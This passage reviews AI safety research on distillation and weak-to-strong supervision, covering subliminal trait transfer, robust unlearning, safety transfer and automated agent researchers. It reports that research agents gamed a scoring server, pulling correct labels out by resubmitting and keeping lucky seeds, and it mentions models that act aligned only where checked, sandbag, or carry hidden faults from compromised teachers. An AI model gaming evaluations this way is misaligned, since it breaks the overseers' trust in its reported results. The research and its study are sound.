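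Feng and colleagues show that part of this fragility came from the training settings. Nief and colleagues had used the same learning rate (the size of each training step) for every rank, but low ranks need larger steps. With the best learning rate for each rank, the preference transferred most strongly at the lowest ranks. After training on 25,800 lists from a teacher with a preference for cats, a student with a rank-1 adapter named the cat as its favourite animal 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a student with all its weights trained. With 500,000 lists, training all the weights also produced strong transfer.

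Penalties that keep a student's weights close to their starting values also strengthened the transfer, even though developers often use such penalties to prevent unintended changes. Feng and colleagues suggest that such limits favour simple solutions, and that adopting the teacher's preference is a simpler way to fit its numbers than memorising them. They expect complex traits to behave differently, but most studies so far have tested simple preferences, such as a favourite animal.

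The result also depends on the system prompt used in testing. The wolf student that was trained with Qwen's default system prompt reached 50.4% when Nief and colleagues tested it with the same prompt, but only 12.9% with an empty one. An auditor who used only the empty prompt might have concluded that the student had picked up little from its teacher.

### What distillation can leave behind

Distillation can also fail to pass on an ability that remains in the teacher. Developers sometimes try to make a model "unlearn" a dangerous ability, but the usual methods only suppress it, and a little further training brings it back. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) found that a student trained from random weights to copy the suppressed model mostly does not acquire the ability.

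Their first experiment shows why correct behavior is not enough. They trained one small model on equal amounts of English and Korean text and another on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to match the English model's outputs, on Korean text as well as English, until the two models' outputs were almost indistinguishable. But when they trained both models on Korean for up to 500 steps, the formerly bilingual model learned it much faster. A student that had copied the same outputs from random starting weights learned Korean about as slowly as the English model. Experiments on removing multiplication and division gave the same result.

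In practice, developers have no model that never learned the dangerous material. Lee and colleagues therefore use a suppressed model as the teacher, in a method they call UNDO:

1. Suppress the unwanted ability with an ordinary unlearning method.
2. Copy the suppressed model and damage the copy by shrinking its weights and adding random noise.
3. Train the damaged copy to match the suppressed model's outputs until it recovers at least 95% of the teacher's performance on the wanted tasks.

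The second step sets the new weights to

(1 − α)θ + αβN

where θ is the suppressed model's weights, N is random noise and β sets the noise level. If α is 0, the copy is undamaged. If α and β are both 1, nothing of the old weights remains. More damage makes the ability harder to relearn, but the copy then needs more training to recover.

At its strongest setting, UNDO made relearning as hard as it was for a model retrained from scratch on perfectly filtered data. The researchers had to label only 0.01% of the pretraining data, but UNDO still used 60% to 80% of the computation of a full retraining. For a large model, this would be practical mainly when the developer was already planning to distil it.

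The results were weaker on Gemma-2-2B, an existing model from which Lee and colleagues tried to remove knowledge relevant to weapons. UNDO made the knowledge harder to recover, but scores on MMLU, the collection of exam questions, fell by an average of 4.88%. Other methods offered a similar trade-off. The researchers suspect they trained the copy too little, since they used only 0.015% as much text as the original pretraining did.

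These findings fit with subliminal learning. A student that shares its teacher's weights is already close to the teacher, so a small update can transfer a trait, and the student already has any ability hidden in those weights. A student with random weights has to learn everything from the teacher's outputs, which show little of a well-suppressed ability.

### Passing on safety from pretraining

Developers may also want a student to inherit something hard to teach directly. Models that learn to refuse harmful requests only after pretraining often become less safe when someone fine-tunes them, even on harmless data. SafeLM, a 1.7-billion-parameter model, is more resilient because its developers built safety into pretraining. They rewrote risky web pages to be safer and turned the worst into refusals or educational articles. But SafeLM is much less capable than the corresponding ordinary model,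 SmolLM2.

Shang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Native Safety Travel?*, tested whether SmolLM2 could acquire this resilience by distillation. Every model also received the same standard safety training. The researchers then fine-tuned each one on school mathematics problems and measured how often it complied with harmful requests, averaged across four tests.

| Model | Harmful compliance before fine-tuning (%) | After (%) | General ability (%) |
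|---|---|---|---|
| SafeLM | 0.16 | 0.80 | 27.4 |
| SmolLM2, standard safety training only | 2.58 | 14.16 | 48.0 |
| SmolLM2, off-policy from SafeLM | 0.31 | 15.47 | 46.5 |
| SmolLM2, on-policy from SafeLM | 0.16 | 5.16 | 48.2 |

Before the mathematics training, the two distilled students looked almost equally safe. Afterwards, the off-policy student was slightly less safe than the model with only standard safety training, while the on-policy student kept much of the resilience of its teacher, SafeLM. On-policy distillation from a teacher with only standard safety training did not help either, and harmful compliance rose to 15.82%. The student kept its resilience only when it both learned from SafeLM and practiced on its own text.

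Shang and colleagues explain that on-policy training lets SafeLM correct harmful answers the student has begun, while off-policy training may miss them because SafeLM writes the text itself. Where the original SmolLM2 would have written a harmful word, on-policy training reduced that word's probability nearly as much as safety pretraining had, and off-policy training reduced it much less.

The explanation is plausible, but the on-policy student minimised reverse KL while the off-policy student minimised forward KL. Some of the difference between them may therefore come from the objective rather than the source of the text.

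The benefit also carried over to larger models from another family, though less completely. For Llama-3-8B, harmful compliance after fine-tuning was 11.86% with distillation from SafeLM and 16.66% without it. But when at least 20% of the fine-tuning examples were harmful, SmolLM2 no longer benefited from distillation, while SafeLM itself remained much safer. Shang and colleagues had only one safety-pretrained teacher to test, so it is unclear how well the method would work with others.

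This transfer was deliberate, and the training text was openly about safety. But a teacher that behaves well in tests may still be unsafe to learn from. Luo, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Does On-Policy Distillation for Safety Pose Backdoor Risks?*, found that a compromised teacher can pass on hidden faults to a student that looks safe in ordinary tests.

### Checking the student as well as the data

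A developer who repeatedly distils models from the same base creates good conditions for subliminal learning in every round. Even if people read and approve all the training text, a trait could pass from one model to the next unnoticed. These experiments mostly followed a trait from one teacher to one student, so they do not show whether a trait would fade over many rounds or build up as ordinary errors can.

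Stricter filtering would help with visible hints but not with signals that mean nothing to a reader. Rewording the data does not reliably remove these signals either. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* reports that paraphrasing can destroy the signal, but *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) cites work in which hidden traits passed through faithful paraphrases. A dataset's effect also depends on how developers use it. Feng and colleagues' students learned very different amounts from the same lists, and Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect*, showed that examples with little effect alone can become harmful when mixed with clean ones.

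One precaution is to give the student a different base model from the teacher's. This should weaken signals that depend on shared weights, but it will not remove hints in the text that any model can pick up. The other base model may also be worse, and starting from random weights takes a lot of compute.

Developers can also test the student directly and compare it with a control that learned the same task from a teacher without the suspected trait. They should test with the system prompt used in training and with others, and ask both direct and everyday questions. Feng and colleagues found that many students answered "Qwen" when asked for their favourite animal in one word, yet brought up the teacher's favourite animal in ordinary conversation. Tests should also cover related traits, because *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that a teacher's preference often spreads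 to similar preferences.

All of these tests require some idea of what to look for. Egan and colleagues propose a way to find an unknown trait by having one teacher write datasets for several different tasks. They fine-tune a separate copy of the base model on each and record how its weights change. A trait should change the weights in much the same way every time, while the skills needed will vary from task to task. The direction to inspect is proportional to

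S⁻¹Δ̄

where Δ̄ is the average change in weights and S measures how much the changes vary between datasets.

For example, suppose four datasets move the weights by 0.9, 0.9, 1.1 and 1.1 in the direction of a trait, and by 1, 5, 1 and 5 in the direction of a skill. The average movement is 1 for the trait and 3 for the skill, so the skill dominates the average change. But the variances are 0.01 and 4, and dividing each average by its variance gives 100 for the trait and 0.75 for the skill.

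The developer can then exaggerate the change in that direction and see how the model behaves. In Egan and colleagues' experiments, models altered this way began to mention the teacher's favourite animal in answers about other subjects. Removing the direction suppressed the preference with almost no loss of skill. However, the method produces a direction even when there is no trait to find, so a person still has to interpret the result. It could also miss a trait that the tasks require. The researchers tested it only on preferences for animals.

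## Weak supervisors training stronger models

In most distillation, the teacher is at least as good at the task as the student. People who supervise AI systems more capable than themselves are in the opposite position. Weak-to-strong supervision simulates this problem with a small model in place of the people and a larger model in place of the more capable AI. Researchers train the larger model on the small model's labels, then test it against correct labels they held back. This resembles sandwiching, but a model replaces the non-experts, so an experiment needs no human participants and can finish within hours.

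Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, set out the usual procedure:

1. Fine-tune a small model on correct labels for half of a dataset. This is the weak supervisor.
2. Have the weak supervisor label the other half.
3. Fine-tune a large model, the strong student, on the weak supervisor's labels.
4. Fine-tune another copy of the large model on correct labels. Its score is the ceiling.

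They measure success by the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (student − weak supervisor) / (ceiling − weak supervisor)

If the weak supervisor answers 60% of test questions correctly, the student 75% and the ceiling model 80%, PGR is (75 − 60) / (80 − 60), or 0.75. A student that copied its supervisor perfectly would score 0, and one that did as well as if it had trained on correct labels would score 1. A high PGR can still mean a small improvement. If the supervisor scored 78% and the ceiling stayed at 80%, a student at 79.5% would also have a PGR of 0.75.

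Burns and colleagues hoped that the weak supervisor's labels would only need to show the stronger model which of its existing abilities to use. For example, a model that can write complicated code probably already has some idea of whether code does what the user asked.

### OpenAI's experiments in 2023

The OpenAI team used base models from the GPT-4 family, which had trained only to predict text. The largest had used about ten million times as much computation in pretraining as the smallest. The team tested them on three kinds of task:

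| Task | PGR with ordinary fine-tuning | What improved it |
|---|---|---|
| 22 sets of yes-or-no language questions | Over 0.2 even with very weak supervisors, often over 0.5 for the largest students | Letting the student overrule its supervisor |
| Chess puzzles | Near 0 with the weakest supervisors, over 0.4 for some small gaps | Going through models of intermediate size |
| Predicting which ChatGPT answer people prefer | About 0.1, almost never over 0.2 | Training on the text of the answers first |

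Students beat their supervisors in nearly every setting. But the results were worst for predicting preferences, which is what the reward model does in RLHF. Burns and colleagues concluded that RLHF would probably work poorly for superhuman models without further advances.

In chess, larger students recovered less of the gap from a given supervisor. Results improved when the smallest model trained a slightly larger one, which then labelled new puzzles for the next size up. The hope, as in iterated amplification, is that several small steps will succeed where one large step fails. Training in steps made little difference on the language questions and none on preferences.

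The largest improvement came from changing the training target. For a yes-or-no question, the new target is

(1 − α)w + αs

where w is the supervisor's probability for "yes", and s is 1 if the student currently favours "yes" and 0 if it favours "no". The weight α starts at 0, so the student first learns the task from its supervisor, and rises to 0.75 for the largest students. Suppose the supervisor gives "yes" a probability of 30% but the student favours "yes". Ordinary training would push the student towards 30%. With α at 0.75, the target is 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1, or 82.5%, so the student becomes more confident in its own answer.

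This "confidence loss" raised the median PGR on the language questions from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8 with the weakest supervisor and the strongest student, but it made smaller students slightly worse. It also reinforces whatever answers the student favors once α has risen, including wrong ones. The researchers set the threshold for "yes" so that half the student's answers in each batch counted as "yes", which requires knowing roughly what share should be "yes".

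EleutherAI, a research group that works on open models, repeated the language experiments using the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen1.5 to supervise the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. The student beat its supervisor on all 21 datasets that left room for improvement. The confidence loss helped on 16 of them, but the gains were too small and uneven to be strong evidence that it works. Its effect was also small in the OpenAI experiments for models of about this size. Having the student relabel its own training data, or removing labels that conflicted with its internal activity, did not reliably help.

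### Why students copy some mistakes and not others

Training on weak labels rewards the student for copying its supervisor, mistakes included. Burns and colleagues found that when the gap between the models was large, the student's accuracy often rose and then fell within one pass through the data. On the language questions, stopping training when accuracy peaked would have raised PGR by about 0.15, but finding the peak required correct labels. With unlimited data, a student that fitted the weak labels perfectly would have a PGR of 0.

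Surprisingly, larger students copied fewer of their supervisors' mistakes than smaller ones did. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) offers a possible reason why students don't copy their supervisors perfectly. In its simplest mathematical model, the supervisor and student are equally capable, but the student sees only a limited number of the supervisor's labels. The simplest solution that fits those labels cannot reproduce the supervisor exactly, so the student can avoid some of the supervisor's errors. The result therefore depends on the number of labels as well as on the difference in ability.

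How much a student improves on its supervisor also depends on the kind of mistakes the supervisor makes. Burns and colleagues made sets of labels that were equally accurate but wrong in different places. When the errors were random, the student could not predict them and became much more accurate than its labels. In another test, the supervisor used only some of the features available to the student, so the student could reproduce the supervisor's mistakes exactly, and it hardly improved on the supervisor.

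### Nine AI agents look for better methods

In 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave the problem to AI agents in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*. The weak supervisor was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat and the student was Qwen3-4B-Base, which has eight times as many parameters. The models' main task was to decide which of two chat replies was better. Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier work and reached a best PGR of 0.23.

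They then started nine agents, each running Claude Opus 4.6. The agents worked separately but shared their findings on a forum and could copy one another's code. They proposed ideas, trained models and sent predictions to a server, which returned a PGR. After five days and 800 hours of combined agent time, they reached a PGR of 0.97. The work cost about $18,000 in computing and model use, or $22 for each hour an agent worked.

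The comparison somewhat favours the agents, which put in more hours and could invent methods while the people tuned existing ones, but the difference is still very large. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that it helped to give each agent a different, deliberately vague starting point, such as reweighting the data. Without this, the agents soon settled on similar ideas, though they still reached almost three times the human score. They were less effective when required to follow a fixed sequence of planning, coding and testing.

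### One of the methods the agents found

A method called EM Posterior reached a PGR of 0.78. It treats the supervisor as a witness who is more reliable on some questions than on others, and works as follows:

1. Ask the student, before any training, which reply is better. Repeat the question with different wordings and with the replies in both orders. The average answer is the student's initial opinion, and the spread shows how stable that opinion is.
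2. Estimate the supervisor's reliability on each example from its confidence, the strength and stability of the student's opinion, and whether the two agree. This step uses no correct labels. It looks for the pattern of reliability that would make the supervisor's actual labels most likely.
3. Combine the supervisor's label with the student's opinion by Bayes' rule to get a new probability that each reply is better.
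4. Train the student on these probabilities.
5. Use the trained student's predictions to estimate the supervisor's reliability again, and recompute the probabilities. The method does two rounds of training and re-estimation.

For example, suppose the student initially gives reply A an 80% chance of being better, which is odds of 4 to 1, but the supervisor chooses B. If the supervisor is right 60% of the time on questions like this, the odds for A become

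4 × (0.4 / 0.6) ≈ 2.7

The new training label therefore gives A a probability of about 73%. If the supervisor were right 90% of the time, the odds of A would be 4 × (0.1 / 0.9), or about 0.44, and A's probability would fall to 31%.

Other methods used the same two sources of information differently. One kept only the half of the examples whose weak labels best fitted how the student already grouped similar text, and had a PGR of 0.75. A simpler one trained first on the labels the supervisor was most confident about and then more gently on all of them, and had a PGR of 0.68.

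Several of these methods rely heavily on the student's predictions from before training. That is sensible when those predictions are more accurate than the supervisor's. But if they reflect a standard that people would reject, EM Posterior may treat people's corrections as noise.

### Shortcuts and hidden labels

Wen and colleagues tried the agents' two best methods on new tasks, retuning only their settings. The first achieved a PGR of 0.94 at judging mathematical answers and 0.47 at judging code, about twice the human baseline for code. The second achieved 0.75 on mathematics but made results worse on code. It relied on the student's judgments before training, which were much less accurate for code.

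Wen and colleagues also tested EM Posterior on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. The score rose by half a point, which was within the noise. The base model's preferences between replies were too weak to correct the labels. The researchers suspect that they asked for those preferences too simply, without letting the model reason first.

The agents also found ways to score well without solving the problem. In the mathematics task, one agent noticed that the most common answer to a question was usually correct, so it ignored the supervisor. In the coding task, agents worked out which model had written each solution and which models tended to be right, or ran the code against tests. They also extracted correct labels from the scoring server by changing one prediction, resubmitting and checking whether the score rose.

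None of the researchers had predicted these tricks. Anthropic disqualified the entries it caught, and the researchers had chosen the chat task for the main search because it was harder to exploit. But agents could submit entries for scoring on the same data as often as they liked, and some trained with many random seeds and kept the luckiest result. The PGR of 0.97 on that data is therefore probably too high. The result on mathematics is better evidence that the leading method works.

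The server could calculate PGR only because it had correct labels. For a task that nobody can judge, there would be no score to guide the search for a method, so developers would have to find one using tasks with known answers and hope it also worked on the task they couldn't judge. In the longer term, Anthropic hopes that a sufficiently general method could train automated researchers to assess vaguer questions, such as whether a research plan is well designed.

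A later study suggests that better scoring helps methods generalise. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents look for ways to reduce ten known faults, including flattery and deception. The agents had to improve on three to five benchmarks at once without seeing the test examples, and the researchers kept another benchmark secret. The leading methods improved the score on the secret benchmark for all ten faults, and the methods chosen for further testing also worked on larger models. When agents searched against only one benchmark, the result did not generalise.

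The agents also beat the best ideas from 28 experienced researchers, although those researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results. But public benchmarks could already measure every fault in the study. Chen and colleagues distinguish this work from scalable oversight, where an automated researcher's errors might go unnoticed because people cannot judge them.

### Transferring a change instead of copying a model

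The agents started from the weak model's labels and looked for better ways to use them. Another approach is to use something other than labels from the weak model. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation*, Feng, Gao and colleagues (2026) train a small model by reinforcement learning and then transfer the resulting change to a larger one.

Ordinary on-policy distillation would make the larger model imitate the small one's weaknesses too. Feng and colleagues instead compare the small model with its earlier self. If T₀ is the small model before reinforcement learning and T is the same model afterwards, the reward for writing token v after text s is

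log( T(v | s) / T₀(v | s) )

The reward is positive if reinforcement learning made the token more likely and negative if it made it less likely. This works because reinforcement learning with a KL penalty leaves a trace of its reward in the trained model. For a complete answer y to a question x, the best possible result of that training satisfies

log( T(y | x) / T₀(y | x) ) = r(x, y)/β − c(x)

where r is the original reward, β is the penalty weight and c(x) is the same for every answer to x. The ratio therefore ranks answers exactly as the original reward did. The larger model trains to increase this ratio, with a penalty of weight α for moving away from its own starting point. In the ideal case, its new probabilities are proportional to

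S₀ × (T / T₀)^(1/α)

where S₀ is the larger model before training.

Suppose a model can either check its work or answer at once, and reinforcement learning has raised a small model's probability of checking from 10% to 20%. A larger model already checks 40% of the time, so imitating the small model would reduce this to 20%. With α at 1, the new method multiplies the larger model's 40% probability of checking by 2 and its 60% probability of answering at once by 80/90. After rescaling so that the two add up to 100%, the probability of checking is 60%.

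The figures are percentages of correct answers on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition. The small model's own score rose from 28.5% to 51.3% with reinforcement learning.

| Larger model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 48.3 | 58.3 |
| R1-Distill-7B | 56.7 | 63.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | 72.5 | 77.6 |

R1-Distill-7B and Qwen3-4B both improved, even though they were already better than the small model. When R1-Distill-7B imitated the small model in the ordinary way, its score fell to about 50%. The method can also save computation. In one comparison, 1,500 steps of reinforcement learning took 160 hours for a 1.5-billion-parameter model and 320 hours for the 7-billion-parameter one on the same number of processors. The transfer added about four hours on a quarter as many processors.

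The reward is reliable only for text that the small models can assess. Training on answers of up to 6,000 tokens gave worse results than stopping at 2,000, perhaps because the small models' judgements became unreliable later in the answers. A higher reward did not always mean better mathematics. Feng and colleagues therefore adjust the penalty during training to keep the average reward near zero.

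*Allspark* (2026) describes other recent methods that transfer what a weak model learned but not its overall behaviour. They may make large models cheaper to train, but the small model's reinforcement learning here depended on mathematics problems with known answers. If its reward had come from people's mistaken preferences, the method would have transferred those too.

### Critiques in place of labels

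A person who cannot solve a problem may still notice that an answer ignores one of its conditions. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) therefore have the weak model comment on the strong model's answers, and the strong model then revises each one. The weak model never has to decide which answer is right.

They first tested this without training, using a 3.8-billion-parameter version of Phi-4 to criticise the 14-billion-parameter version. The figures measure how often at least one of the strong model's answers was correct. GPQA Diamond contains difficult science questions, and IFEval tests whether a model follows precise instructions.

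| Method | GPQA, 1 attempt | GPQA, 16 attempts | IFEval, 1 attempt | IFEval, 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong model alone | 50.5 | 83.8 | 61.6 | 77.8 |
| With weak critiques | 52.0 | 90.4 | 72.1 | 90.8 |
| With the worst critiques | 51.5 | 83.3 | 68.3 | 88.0 |

Where possible, the researchers chose as "worst critiques" ones that had turned a correct answer into a wrong one. With 16 attempts at GPQA, using these critiques removed the whole benefit. On IFEval, the strong model still did far better with them than alone, so much of the improvement there may come from having a second try. The experiment did not test this by having the model revise without a critique.

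To make the benefit last, Jin and colleagues trained the strong model in repeated rounds:

1. The strong model writes eight answers to each question.
2. The weak model criticises each answer.
3. The strong model revises its answers using the critiques.
4. The researchers keep a critique only if the revised answer is correct and the critique is relevant and useful.
5. The strong model learns by on-policy distillation from a copy of itself that has the critique in its prompt.

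Average accuracy on IFEval rose from 61.6% to 68.7%. On 121 GPQA questions, with a different pair of models, it rose from 38.2% to a peak of 42.7%, then fell to 39.3% by the end of training. The GPQA result is weak evidence because the gain was small and choosing the best round required knowing the correct answers.

The fourth step also requires correct answers, which is the main obstacle to using this method where people can't judge the result. If critiques aren't checked against those answers, a misleading one could teach the model to abandon a correct answer. Jin and colleagues have shown that a weak critic can help a stronger model, but their method still needs someone to identify the helpful critiques.

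### Choosing supervisors by what the student learns

Developers often have several imperfect supervisors, and can combine them instead of relying only on the most accurate. In *EnsemW2S*, Agrawal, Ding and colleagues (2025) trained a series of weak models on easy questions, training each new model more heavily on the words that earlier ones had got wrong. They then used the combined models to label hard questions for a stronger student, giving more weight to the more accurate models. The student improved by up to 3.2% on familiar kinds of question and by about 2.3% on hard questions from a different dataset.

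Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, show that a supervisor's accuracy can be a poor guide to its value for training. Suppose one supervisor marks essays erratically, while another always gives extra marks for length. Even if the second is more accurate overall, a student model can easily learn to reward length, but may be unable to learn the first supervisor's erratic mistakes.

For one simple kind of student, Li and Cai divide the supervisor's average squared error into a part K that the student can learn and a part F that it cannot. If B is the error the student would make even with correct labels, then

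supervisor's error = K + F

student's error = K + B

The student beats its supervisor whenever F is greater than B. In one of their examples, the supervisors' average error is 5 in two situations, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other. These figures would result if B were 2 and the supervisors' error split into K = 1 and F = 4 in the first, and K = 4 and F = 1 in the second.

Measuring how often supervisors agree cannot solve this problem, because agreement does not reveal a mistake that they all make. Li and Cai construct two situations with the same unlabelled data and the same labels from each supervisor. The best mixture gives the first supervisor a weight of 5/8 in one situation and 3/8 in the other. A developer without any correct labels cannot tell which situation applies.

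A modest number of correct labels can settle the matter. With n of them, the expected cost of choosing imperfect weights is at most

v²d / n

where v² limits the average squared size of the labels, and d is at most one less than the number of supervisors. Doubling the number of correct labels halves this limit. The number needed does not grow with the complexity of the student's internal representation.

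In simulations, the correlation between supervisors' accuracy and their value to the student was 0.70 when errors were spread evenly, but only 0.34 when they followed a pattern. The theory covers students that learn linearly from fixed features, and Li and Cai did not test it on real language models. The theory is still a good reason to check the student's errors as well as the supervisor's.

### Whether a small model is a fair substitute for people

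The most serious doubt about weak-to-strong experiments is that a strong model may copy people's mistakes more easily than a small model's. Language models become very good at predicting what people will say because they train on enormous amounts of human writing, and they get no comparable practice at predicting small models. The experiments may therefore understate the risk that training produces the instrumental model, which answers as its human labeller would.

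Burns and colleagues tested an extreme case in which the supervisor was easy to copy. They added a sentence to each question stating whether the supervisor thought the proposed answer was correct. Average PGR fell from about 0.2 to 0.002. With the confidence loss, it fell from about 0.8 to 0.046. The students must have had much the same knowledge as before, but copying had become the easiest way to fit the labels.

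They reply that researchers can make the experiments more realistic, for instance by having eight- or nine-year-olds supervise today's strongest models. They also point out that the confidence loss still helped on several tasks in the extreme test. The research plan is reasonable, but an average PGR of 0.046 is a poor result for the method that had worked best on these questions.

Another difference is that the strong student may already have seen people solve the task. Questions like those in the language datasets appear widely online with answers, but nobody has written down answers to questions beyond human ability. To test whether this mattered, Burns and colleagues used image models that had learned from pictures without labels. They used labels from AlexNet, a much weaker image-recognition network, to train simple classifiers on the stronger models' features. PGR was about 0.5, so a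 student can exceed its supervisor even if it has not previously seen labels for the task. But people can easily recognise the objects in the pictures, so the test does not show that weak labels can bring out knowledge that people lack.

The analogy also assumes that the student does not resist correction. Burns and colleagues expect base models to be highly capable but to have no long-term goals, and therefore no reason to deceive their trainers. They plan to draw out such a model's knowledge first and then use it to train a safe agent. They say their assumption about base models needs checking. It is harder to rely on for a model that has already had extensive reinforcement learning.

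A model that behaved well only where its supervisor could check would pass many tests. Jin and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Yang and colleagues that found similar behavior in strong models, which satisfied their weak supervisors on questions the supervisors understood but remained misaligned on others. If a model deliberately underperformed even when trained on correct labels, the ceiling would be too low, and PGR would overstate how much of its ability the student had recovered.

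Burns and colleagues did not test what happens when another model optimises against a reward model trained on weak labels, which could expose flaws that ordinary test questions miss. They suggest that light optimisation might be enough, or that people could consult the trained model without using it as a reward. They also think that weak supervision only needs to work for the first models that can do alignment research, which could then help align their successors. This is easier than supervising AI of any ability, but it makes mistakes in those first models especially serious.

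EleutherAI argues that even if the student model generalised well, developers would need to verify this with something more reliable than ordinary human labels. Burns and colleagues see weak-to-strong training as a complement to methods in which AI helps people judge more accurately. Those methods could provide better labels for a small sample of hard questions, which developers could use to check whether the student had learned the task or its supervisors' mistakes.
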